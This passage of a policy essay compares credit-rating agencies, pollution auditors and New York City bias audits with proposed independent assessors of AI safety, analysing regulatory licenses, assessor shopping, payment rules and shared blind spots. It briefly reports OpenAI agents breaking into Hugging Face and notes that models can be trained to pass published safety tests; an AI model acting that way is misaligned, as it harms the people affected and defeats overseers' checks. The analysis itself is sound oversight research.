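Suppose an agency moves the bonds up one notch, from BB+ to BBB-. The insurer then needs $1 million less capital, which saves it $100,000 a year if its capital costs 10% annually. In return, it will accept slightly less interest on the bonds, so the company that issued them gains too. Both would pay for the higher rating whether or not the company had become any safer.

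Several companies defaulted on short-term debt, known as commercial paper, in 1989 and 1990. The SEC responded by limiting each money market fund, which savers treat much like a bank account, to 5% of its assets in paper rated below the top grade. Funds' holdings of this second-tier paper fell from $24.7 billion in late 1989 to $23 million in December 1991, according to a study by the economists Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post that Partnoy cites. The extra interest that second-tier borrowers paid rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points between June 1990 and February 1991. The rule cannot explain the whole drop in holdings, since it would have let funds keep far more second-tier paper than they did. A recession, the defaults themselves and fear of bad publicity presumably explain the rest.

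The last major step before the crisis concerned securitization, in which a bank pools loans and sells claims on the repayments in ranked classes, or tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out every tranche below it. *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), issued by the four federal regulators of banks and thrifts (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS), tied the capital a bank had to hold against a tranche to the tranche's rating. A bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA tranches and $8 for every $100 of BBB tranches.

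The regulators had good reasons. They wanted capital to match risk more closely, they had consulted on the idea for seven years, and most commenters favored it. They also told banks that meeting the capital rule was no substitute for managing their own risks, much as the Comptroller had in 1936.

### The regulatory license argument

Partnoy illustrates the argument with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, buyers pay for its grades because they have proved accurate, and the company would lose its customers if it passed bad meat. Then the government decides that people may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies may award the grade. The company can now pass meat full of fat and filler and still keep its customers, as long as the government keeps it approved.

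Let *I* be what a buyer would pay for the information in a grade, and *L* the value of the legal permission that comes with it, which Partnoy calls a regulatory license. Without the rule, the company can charge at most *I*, which shrinks toward zero as its grades become unreliable. With the rule, it can charge up to *I* + *L*, and *L* does not depend on reliability. Competition among many graders would push the price down to the cost of grading, but a short list of approved companies keeps it high.

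Applied to credit ratings, the argument runs as follows:

1. Legal rules create a demand for ratings beyond the demand for information.
2. Regulators accept ratings from only a few agencies.
3. Demand therefore survives inaccuracy, because an approved agency's bad rating confers the same permission as its good one.
4. So an agency's reputation among investors no longer disciplines the quality of its work.

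Continued demand for ratings does not by itself show that a good reputation became useless to an agency. An investor choosing among three approved agencies might still prefer the most accurate one, and the agencies would then have to compete on accuracy even though the law guaranteed them business as a group.

Thomas McGuire, then an executive vice president of Moody's, described the incentive to inflate ratings in a 1995 speech that Partnoy quotes. An insurer may want the high interest on a risky bond without the heavy capital charge. If an agency inflates the rating, the agency and the banker collect their fees, the borrower sells its debt, and the insurer gets its bond at a low capital charge. The agency loses no credibility because it has misled nobody in the deal: "The insurance companies know exactly what they are doing." The customers of an approved agency may therefore prefer an inaccurate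 rating. The insurer's policyholders need an accurate one, but they do not choose the agency.

Partnoy also points to product testing. Insurance companies founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901, and by the early 1920s shoppers trusted its label on electrical appliances although no regulation supported it. A private tester can evidently build a reputation without legal help, but the example doesn't show that legal help destroys one. The federal workplace safety agency later approved the laboratory as a tester and then opened the work to rivals, ten of which had approval by 1993, and nothing like the collapse in mortgage ratings followed.

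His comparison with Europe is weaker. European companies bought fewer ratings in the 1980s and 1990s, which he attributes to the lack of American-style rules. But they also borrowed more from banks, which would have reduced demand for bond ratings whatever the rules were.

### A test of what legal status is worth

The value of a rating's information is hard to separate from the value of its legal effect because investors normally get both at once. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found a case in which only the legal effect changed. In February 2003 the SEC certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), a Canadian firm that already rated many of the same borrowers as its three American rivals. Investors could already read DBRS's ratings, but after certification the ratings also counted under the investment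 rules.

After DBRS was certified, bond yields shifted to reflect how its ratings differed from those of the other agencies. For each notch by which DBRS rated a company higher than the others did, the company's cost of borrowing fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. This suggests that ratings mattered as more than information, since certification should otherwise have changed little.

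Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect of certification came from companies that DBRS rated better than its rivals did. This fits the legal explanation, since a favorable rating can get a company's bonds better treatment under the rules, while an unfavorable one from an extra agency often changes nothing. If certification had instead led investors to take DBRS's opinions more seriously by showing that it was good at its job, its unfavorable ratings should have mattered as well.

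This is strong evidence that legal rules make ratings more valuable. It doesn't show whether the rules make ratings less accurate, and DBRS may have rated all of those companies correctly.

### The mortgage ratings and the Commission's findings

The agencies' worst failure was in rating mortgage securities. Lenders made loans to home buyers with poor credit, and banks pooled the loans and divided the pools into tranches. The agencies typically gave 80% to 95% of a subprime deal their highest grade.

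The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crash, reported that Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private American companies had that rating in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports downgrades for structured finance as a whole, which also includes securities built from other kinds of loans. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

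A downgrade is a revised opinion, not a default, so these figures overstate how much investors lost. But AAA is an agency's safest grade and means it sees almost no chance of trouble, so agencies that downgraded AAA ratings that often must have been badly wrong.

According to Senator Carl Levin's opening statement for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, with most of the growth coming from complex products. The think tank Demos noted that Moody's had the highest profit margin in the S&P 500 in five of the years from 2000 to 2007. The license argument predicts high profits alongside bad work, but agencies would also have prospered in a boom if investors had failed to notice the bad work.

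Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* records that the Commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", though four members dissented. The majority also blamed the Federal Reserve for not setting prudent lending standards, and banks for thin capital, hidden borrowing and poor management. It found that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the agencies. This finding supports the view that ratings did great damage, but it doesn't show that the law caused the reliance, since people can rely blindly on a rating that no law requires them to use.

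The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* supports the license argument more directly. It concludes that federal rules limiting some institutions to investment-grade securities (BBB or better) encouraged bankers and investors to seek top ratings and agencies to supply them. The same passage lists four other causes first: the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, and too few staff and other resources.

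### Rival explanations

Corporate bonds pose the greatest difficulty for the license argument. The same agencies rated them under the same rules, and a BBB on a company's bonds had much the same legal force as a BBB on a mortgage tranche. If legal status alone ruined ratings, it should have ruined both kinds. But corporate ratings held up far better in the crisis, despite errors such as the investment-grade rating Lehman Brothers had until it failed. Their earlier record was also respectable. Between 1900 and 1943, about 10% of the debt in Moody's top grade defaulted, against more than 40% of the debt rated Ba, its equivalent of BB.

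Partnoy had offered a partial answer years before the crisis. He argued that agencies kept corporate ratings in line with defaults largely by correcting them after bad news became public. Companies publish accounts, their shares trade every day, and analysts write about them, so an agency that falls behind can catch up using public information. A mortgage tranche had no share price and few outside analysts. On this view, a license removes the penalty for errors, and errors accumulate where nobody else is checking. This is plausible, but it narrows the argument, because the license then explains only why bad ratings went unpunished and not what made them bad.

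The most popular explanation is that issuers pay for the ratings. The agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors at about the time the SEC created the NRSRO category, so the effects of issuer payment and regulation are hard to separate. They may also depend on each other. An agency paid by issuers has a reason to flatter them, but it ordinarily also has to worry that investors will stop believing its ratings. McGuire complained that regulation had removed this restraint.

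The agencies blamed an honest mistake. S&P said that its downgrades reflected a housing collapse that few people had foreseen, and denied having caused the crisis, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. This explanation has some merit. Many banks, investors and economists made the same mistake with their own money or reputations at stake. Government supervisors had no licenses to sell, yet the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that they kept rating troubled banks as safe and sound, often until just before the banks collapsed.

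However, the agencies' defense of honest error does not explain well why they lacked staff and other resources. The license argument explains it better, because a company that doubles its revenue in five years can afford to check its models, and would probably have done so if it feared for its reputation.

The remaining explanation is that investors were credulous. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that even billions of dollars in highly rated mortgage securities would not have "excited my attention". No regulation stopped the bank from examining those securities. If investors trusted ratings because doing so was easy, they would have trusted them without any legal rules, and repealing the rules would not make them careful. Seventy years of official use may have taught investors to trust ratings, as bankers feared in 1936, but an official endorsement differs from a license.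 A disclaimer might weaken the endorsement's effect on investors' beliefs, but it would not change the license's effect on their costs.

Repealing the rules that rely on ratings should show which explanation is right. Congress ordered reforms in 2010, but *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) argued that regulators had thwarted them. If so, nobody has properly tested the explanations.

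The evidence supports the first two premises well. The third is logically sound, since a rule that requires only a grade from an approved agency treats accurate and inaccurate grades alike. The claim that reputation stopped working is true of some deals but exaggerated in general. Legal reliance on ratings probably made the mortgage failure larger and slower to correct, but the evidence does not show that the failure would have been avoided without it.

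### The premises applied to AI

A regulatory license exists only where a favorable result brings a legal benefit. The EU's certificates for high-risk systems clearly qualify, because a provider that needs one cannot sell without it. The presumption of reasonable care in the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would also qualify. Connecticut's pilot creates a small license, because a verified developer may show a jury its verification as evidence. The Illinois audit duty creates no license, because a developer meets the duty by buying an audit, even if the result is unfavorable.

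The premise that there are few approved assessors probably holds for AI even where the law sets no limit. Connecticut will approve at most five verification organizations, and the federal FRONTIER Act would require a license. But people who can test an advanced model, and developers willing to give them access, are scarcer than official approvals. A legislature can avoid the SEC's mistake of creating a category without defining it, and both of these schemes list criteria for entry and removal, but it cannot create qualified testers by passing a law.

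*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, who would compete to achieve them. The paper cites the rating agencies in 2008 as a case that shows the limits of private regulation, and thanks Partnoy for comments on a draft. To address those limits, it calls for close government oversight of the private regulators. In the meat example, the grader would then worry about satisfying the government instead of its customers, which works well if the government can tell good meat from bad.

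Whether demand for AI safety assessments would survive inaccuracy depends on regulators' ability to identify and remove inaccurate assessors. The removal rules in Connecticut and in the FRONTIER Act are much tougher on paper than the treatment of the rating agencies. But regulators turn to private assessors partly because they lack the expertise to judge the work themselves. They may also hesitate to remove one of three or four assessors if developers would then have nobody left to hire.

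According to the argument about ratings, reputation disciplined the agencies less after regulators began to rely on them. It had time to develop before then, because the agencies had sold their opinions to willing investors for about twenty years before the first rule. Outside assessment of AI is only a few years old, and nobody knows which assessors are reliable. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) explains that reputation can fail to discipline auditors, rating agencies and similar firms if the market cannot observe their mistakes, if one client's fees become too important, or if a boom makes everyone less careful. AI assessment looks vulnerable to all three. Legal reliance would therefore have less discipline to destroy than it had in finance, but legislators would also be relying on assessors that no market had tested.

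METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it has no license to sell in the ordinary sense. But if the law gave developers a benefit for being assessed, competitors that do charge could enter the market, and developers would be free to choose them instead.

### Where the comparison weakens

Bonds default often enough for people to check ratings against results. If an agency expects 10 of 1,000 bonds to default within five years and 100 do, everyone can see the discrepancy, though a recession might explain some of it.

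Catastrophes give no such feedback. Suppose assessors approve models on the basis that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, but the true chance is 1 in 100. With 20 such models in use and independent risks, the probability of no catastrophe in five years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the assessors' estimate were correct, the probability would be about 90%, so a clean record would barely distinguish accurate assessors from those who understated the risk tenfold.

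Smaller failures are easier to count. Outsiders can repeat a capability test, attack a safeguard that an assessor called strong, or tally crimes like the one against the hospital. Assessors could build a track record on these, but it would be only indirect evidence of how well they judge rarer and larger dangers.

The precedent is still worrying because AI assessments have more in common with the mortgage ratings that failed than with the corporate ratings that held up. Corporate ratings were based on decades of default data and had received plenty of outside scrutiny. Mortgage tranches were new, a single fall in house prices could hit them all, and the agencies drew most of their data from a period without such a fall.

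Finance also had market prices as a measure of credit risk. Partnoy proposed replacing ratings in regulation with credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand on a risky bond, because spreads move as soon as investors learn something. The danger that an AI model will help someone attack a hospital has no market price, so a legislator who distrusts the assessors has no comparable number to use instead.

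The cases also differ in who bears the losses. A bond investor can read the rating, do more research, demand a higher return or refuse to buy, but the patient in the hospital case has none of these options. Financial failures hurt strangers too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that about four million families had lost their homes, and most of them had surely never looked at a rating. But some of the people who relied on bad ratings lost their own money, which gave them a reason to complain and eventually to be more careful. An AI developer with a legal presumption in its favor would gain directly from an assessor's leniency, because it could use the assessor's mistake as a defense against the person the mistake had injured. That goes further than anything in the insurer's arrangement with its rating agency.

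AI assessors have only a dozen or so potential customers, the developers with published safety frameworks, and even fewer for the FRONTIER Act's continuous assessments. An agency with 1,000 clients that pay equally risks 0.1% of its revenue by offending one of them, while an assessor with five risks 20%. The rating agencies' mortgage business was closer to the second case, because a few investment banks brought them many deals.

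One advantage of a small market is that regulators could read every report on a dozen developers and have a public institute repeat some of the tests, which no one could have done for 45,000 mortgage securities. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would at least have the reports, but they would need enough specialists of their own to find the mistakes in them.

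## Who chooses and pays the assessor

When the law defers to assessments, a developer has a financial reason to care who examines its model. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in compensation for harm from a model, and a presumption of reasonable care would cut that by 40%. A pass from any assessor whose results the law accepts is then worth $20 million to the developer, regardless of how careful the assessor is.

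### The arithmetic of assessor shopping

Assessor shopping means choosing among assessors, or among their results, to get the most favorable one. It can work even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors judge independently and each wrongly passes an unsafe system 20% of the time. The chance that all three fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so a developer that needs only one pass and can withhold the failing results will get a pass about 49% of the time. If the law requires a pass from all three, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

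The last column of the table assumes that 10% of all systems are unsafe and that safe systems always pass.

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe system passes | Share of passed systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor, whom the developer does not choose | 20% | 2.2% |
| Any one pass out of three | 49% | 5.1% |
| All three must pass it | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring a system to pass three assessments means that developers pay three fees and more safe systems fail. If each assessor also wrongly fails a safe system 10% of the time, independently of the others, 27% of safe systems will fail at least one assessment.

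The figures also apply only if the assessors' mistakes are independent. If all three always make the same mistakes, an unsafe system passes 20% of the time under every rule. The figures also leave out competition between assessors. An assessor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival and relax its own standard.

Something like this apparently happened with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool bonds, loans or existing mortgage tranches and divide the pool into new tranches. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one. If the agencies' errors had been honest and independent, a second AAA should have made default less likely. Each agency also raised ratings above its model's output when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. Legally requiring two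 passes from agencies that behaved this way would have added little protection.

### What competition did to credit ratings

Proposals for private AI regulators, including Clark and Hadfield's, usually count on competition to improve the regulators' work. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether competition improved corporate ratings. Fitch, long far behind Moody's and S&P, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under different levels of competition.

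The two larger agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. An increase of one standard deviation (14 percentage points) in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one notch higher for about one company in five. Comparing each company with itself over time lowers the estimate to one in nine and makes it less statistically certain.

Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. Company accounts predicted defaults as well where Fitch's share was high as they did elsewhere, which suggests that the difference did not arise simply because Fitch had expanded in industries where defaults were hard to predict.

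Ratings shopping does not explain the result, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every public corporate bond whether or not the borrower paid, so a company could not suppress a bad rating by going to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would have protected, which weakened the agencies' incentive to be accurate. They also cite research suggesting that competition improves stock analysts' forecasts. But investors pay for analysts' work, and analysts' predictions quickly prove right or wrong. AI assessors are closer to rating agencies in both respects. They also cannot examine a model properly unless its developer gives them access, so a developer could shop for a favorable assessor as well as benefit from falling standards.

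In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the big agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that its own model supported. A 2009 draft of the paper put the average difference at 12.1 percentage points, with 84% of the adjustments upward. The increases were largest for the deals where the model supported the least AAA. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency awarded 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

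An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, which may omit factors such as the experience of a CDO's managers or protections such as insurance. But these factors did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. According to the draft, the banks that assembled CDOs could also shop for ratings easily. They could run the agency's software before asking for a rating, and if they and the agency disagreed, they could pay a small fee and go to another agency.

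This shows the value of having both numbers, though it doesn't establish what the analysts were thinking. An AI assessor also reaches its overall risk judgment by adjusting what its tests suggest. If assessors had to record what the tests alone suggested and why they departed from it, outsiders could later check whether the departures mostly favored the client.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

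In the market covered by the rating studies, issuers paid for the ratings throughout. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly varied who chose and paid the auditor.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

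The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half into a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
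- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but engineers who remeasured found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the false reports under the old system were due more to its incentives than to the character of its auditors.

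The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor whose readings were checked would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants hired their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

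This is the best available evidence on the question, but it applies only partly to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again, and a second AI assessor can rerun a capability test or attack the same safeguard. However, nobody can check an estimated probability of catastrophe by measuring it again.

### New York City's bias audits

Among AI systems, hiring software has been subject to compulsory outside audits the longest. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

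The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial group and sex. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that the law bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in a company that did. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

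For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports. An employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so the other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously low. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding the audit may have been sensible for the client, because the maximum fine is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit based on an unfavorable audit could cost far more.

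*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, with 116 audits by 11 auditors published up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every bad number. Companies that published audits in both 2023 and 2024 almost always kept the same auditor.

The quality of the audits was the larger problem. Most were missing the race or sex of some applicants, which could have changed the results. A few used invented data, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores could not show how the tool treats real people. Another auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, but Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of a tool failing.

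The city did little to catch any of this. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

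Local Law 144 involves no deference to the audit, because a good result gives an employer no legal protection. To the extent that employers shopped for results, they did so by withholding those that could hurt them. A law that also rewarded good results would give employers a reason to look for an auditor more likely to produce one.

### Weil's objection and the reply

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, applies the same worry to IVOs. He argues that if developers choose and pay their IVO, IVOs have a reason to grade leniently and developers have a reason to pick the most lenient one, so competition lowers standards. A liability shield makes this worse, because developers then gain only from the precautions that earn the shield, rather than from every cheap one.

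Supporters of private assessment often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their electrical goods. Weil answers that the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so manufacturers want a safety mark that buyers trust. In our hospital case, the patient did not buy the model, and the developer's customers might not care much whether criminals could misuse it against her.

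Advocates of IVOs reply that the state can license them and revoke the licenses of those that grade too leniently. Weil argues that a government able to second-guess the IVOs' technical judgments would have much less need of them, and that a government without that ability cannot tell a lenient IVO from a good one. Weil would have insurers do the assessing instead, since they would lose money on their mistakes.

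The reply deserves more credit than Weil gives it. Checking a sample is much easier than doing all the work, and in Gujarat a system that included checks on a fifth of the readings sharply reduced false reports. A public institute could check IVOs the same way, by repeating some of their tests.

But a power to revoke licenses does little by itself. Gujarat's regulator had that power before the experiment, and auditors lied anyway because hardly anyone was checking. Repeated tests would also expose false factual claims more readily than poor judgments. If an IVO reports a model's capabilities correctly and then calls the remaining risk acceptable, a regulator that wants to revoke its license has to dispute that opinion, and the IVO will defend it in court.

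### Payment rules in SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act

According to the text of SB 813 that GovBuddy reproduces, the criteria that California's agency must consider for IVOs allow an IVO to accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not if the payment or its amount depends on the result. The IVO must also be independent of that company in its operations and management. Each year it must report changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

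These rules prohibit the most obvious incentive, a bonus for passing, but they don't address the prospect of repeat business. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $2 million a year and would ordinarily keep it for five years. An IVO that gives an unwelcome answer in the first year collects its full fee for that year but may lose the next $8 million, even though no contract term made that money depend on the result.

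The reference to market rates is presumably meant to stop developers from overpaying a friendly assessor, but underpayment can be just as harmful. In Gujarat, the market rate was too low to cover the measurements, because customers who wanted only a favorable report had no reason to pay for more. The agency should read "reasonable" as setting a minimum as well as a maximum.

The federal FRONTIER Act relies more on licensing, which depends on an IVO's independence from the AI industry. Yet Weil understands the bill to let developers select and pay their IVOs. An IVO whose clients are all AI developers would get all its income from the industry it must be independent of. If that disqualified it, the scheme would have no IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to accept a lesser degree of independence.

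| System | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers, on 20% of readings |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | A city department, mainly after complaints |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may, at market rates and whatever the result | A state agency, under procedures due by 2028 |
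| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, on Weil's account | The Under Secretary, who may order extra assessments |

### METR and OpenAI's credits

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of what independence should mean. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

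Unlike a fee, the credits could not be used to pay salaries, and METR would have had no financial reason to please OpenAI if it never expected to need access again. But METR does expect to need it, because an assessor that studies advanced models needs their developers' cooperation year after year. A donor-funded nonprofit that lost this cooperation would have little left to assess. OpenAI therefore had some potential leverage over METR even though it paid METR nothing.

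A strict ban on help from the assessed company would have been a mistake here, because METR would have needed $400,000 from its donors and only OpenAI could supply the records of what its agents did. A better rule would depend on whether the company could withdraw its help if it disliked the findings. Credits that a company commits in advance, in a fixed amount and with no right to approve the report, are much less dangerous than credits it hands out week by week.

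Apart from questions of payment, the choice of model matters because an investigator's model might overlook the same things as a closely related model it is assessing, or describe that model's behavior too favorably. An investigator can guard against this by having people, or another company's model, review a sample of the same material. This costs little compared with repeating the whole investigation, and a statute could reasonably require it.

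### Assigning assessors

The most direct remedy for shopping is to take the choice of assessor away from the developer. With one randomly assigned assessor, the unsafe system in the earlier example passes 20% of the time instead of 49%. Random assignment also weakens assessors' incentive to cater to developers, because being lenient wins them no future clients.

Congress came close to doing this for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to give each structured product its initial rating. House and Senate negotiators weakened it, so the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, instead told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended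 a public roundtable. The roundtable took place in 2013, but the SEC never set up the system.

Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would assume the government had approved an assigned rating. Both objections have some force, although the Gujarat experiment addressed the first by checking auditors' work and paying the accurate ones more. But the law also allowed the SEC to do nothing, which probably mattered as much as the arguments. A legislature that wants assigned assessors should require assignment in the statute.

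For AI, the small number of qualified assessors is a greater obstacle. Random assignment among three organizations is possible, but one may specialize in cyberattacks and another in biological weapons, and developers may have sound security reasons for refusing the third. A public body could let a developer object to one name on a list without letting it choose the assessor. The European Union appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan, and can draw on them for some of this work.

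### Pooled funding and limits on other business

Under pooled funding, developers pay a compulsory charge into a common fund, and a public body pays the assessors from it. An assessor loses no income by failing a developer, since the fund pays its fee either way. The fund can also set fees high enough to cover careful work. The Gujarat researchers raised their fund from outside sources for a two-year study, so the experiment does not show whether an industry would tolerate a permanent charge. Developers who disliked the assessments might still lobby together for a smaller charge.

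A pool could hold computing credits as well as money. If every large developer contributed credits in advance, an investigator in METR's position could draw on them without asking the company under investigation, and could use several companies' models.

Pooled funding works poorly unless assessors are also assigned. A developer that still chose its own assessor could favor lenient ones, who would then earn more from the fund.

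Legislators have been more willing to restrict what else an assessor sells. Duflo and colleagues note that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act both limit the other services that financial auditors or rating agencies may offer companies they examine. Without such limits, an auditor might go easy on a client to win a larger consulting contract. Such limits would matter for AI too. Apollo Research, for example, is building a business in monitoring tools, and it could assess a developer that also buys them. But a ban on other services would leave the assessment fee in place. Strict limits could also drive away firms that cannot survive on assessments alone, in a field that already has too few.

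Other reforms target particular practices. Three former SEC chairmen supported making public companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it in 2002. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, which suggests that rotation achieves little if the client picks the replacement. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer took its final rating elsewhere.

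An easier remedy is to make shopping for assessors visible. The law could require developers to register every assessment with a regulator before it starts, and assessors to send the regulator every result, including results from assessments that the developer cancels. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a similar public repository for bias audits. Under such a rule, a developer with one pass and two failures would have to explain the failures. The rule would not catch a developer that shops before signing a contract. Banks could run the rating agencies' software on a CDO before requesting a rating, and a developer can often run assessors' published tests on its own model and approach only the assessor whose tests it expects to pass.

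## When every system is judged by the same tests

If a single organization examined every model with the same tests, developers could not shop for a more lenient assessor. But whatever that organization overlooked would go unnoticed in every model on the market.

If the same few assessors or methods judged most AI systems, the result would be an assessment monoculture, and one blind spot would affect all of those systems. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field planted with a single crop.

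### How a law can create a monoculture

An approval list can leave the market with very few assessors, as the SEC's handling of NRSROs did. Connecticut will approve at most five verification organizations, and each proposes which risks it will cover. If only one of the five covers cyberattacks, every model verified for that risk will depend on that organization's methods.

When a law names a standard, many assessors can end up working alike. The EU's harmonized standards will give systems that follow them a presumption of conformity, so a notified body gains nothing by testing for something else and annoys its client if it does. California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence in court if the auditor followed a standard identified under the act, so an auditor that used a better method of its own would offer its clients less certain help in a lawsuit.

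A fixed threshold on a known test changes how developers train their models. If a rule requires models to refuse 95% of the dangerous requests in a published test, developers will train them until they do, and the score will then be a poor guide to how the models treat other requests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Even unrelated assessors could all reach the same wrong conclusion if they run the same test.

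### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two assessors examine the same flawed model, and each misses the flaw with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the assessors always make the same ones. The probability that both miss the flaw is:

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Two independent assessors would both miss the flaw with probability *p*², and the rest of the formula is the probability added by their shared mistakes. If *p* is 20%, both miss the flaw 4% of the time when *r* is 0, 12% when *r* is 0.5, and 20% when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, the second assessment adds nothing. Even when *r* is 0.5, it helps much less than it appears to, because if one assessor misses the flaw, the other also misses it 60% of the time.

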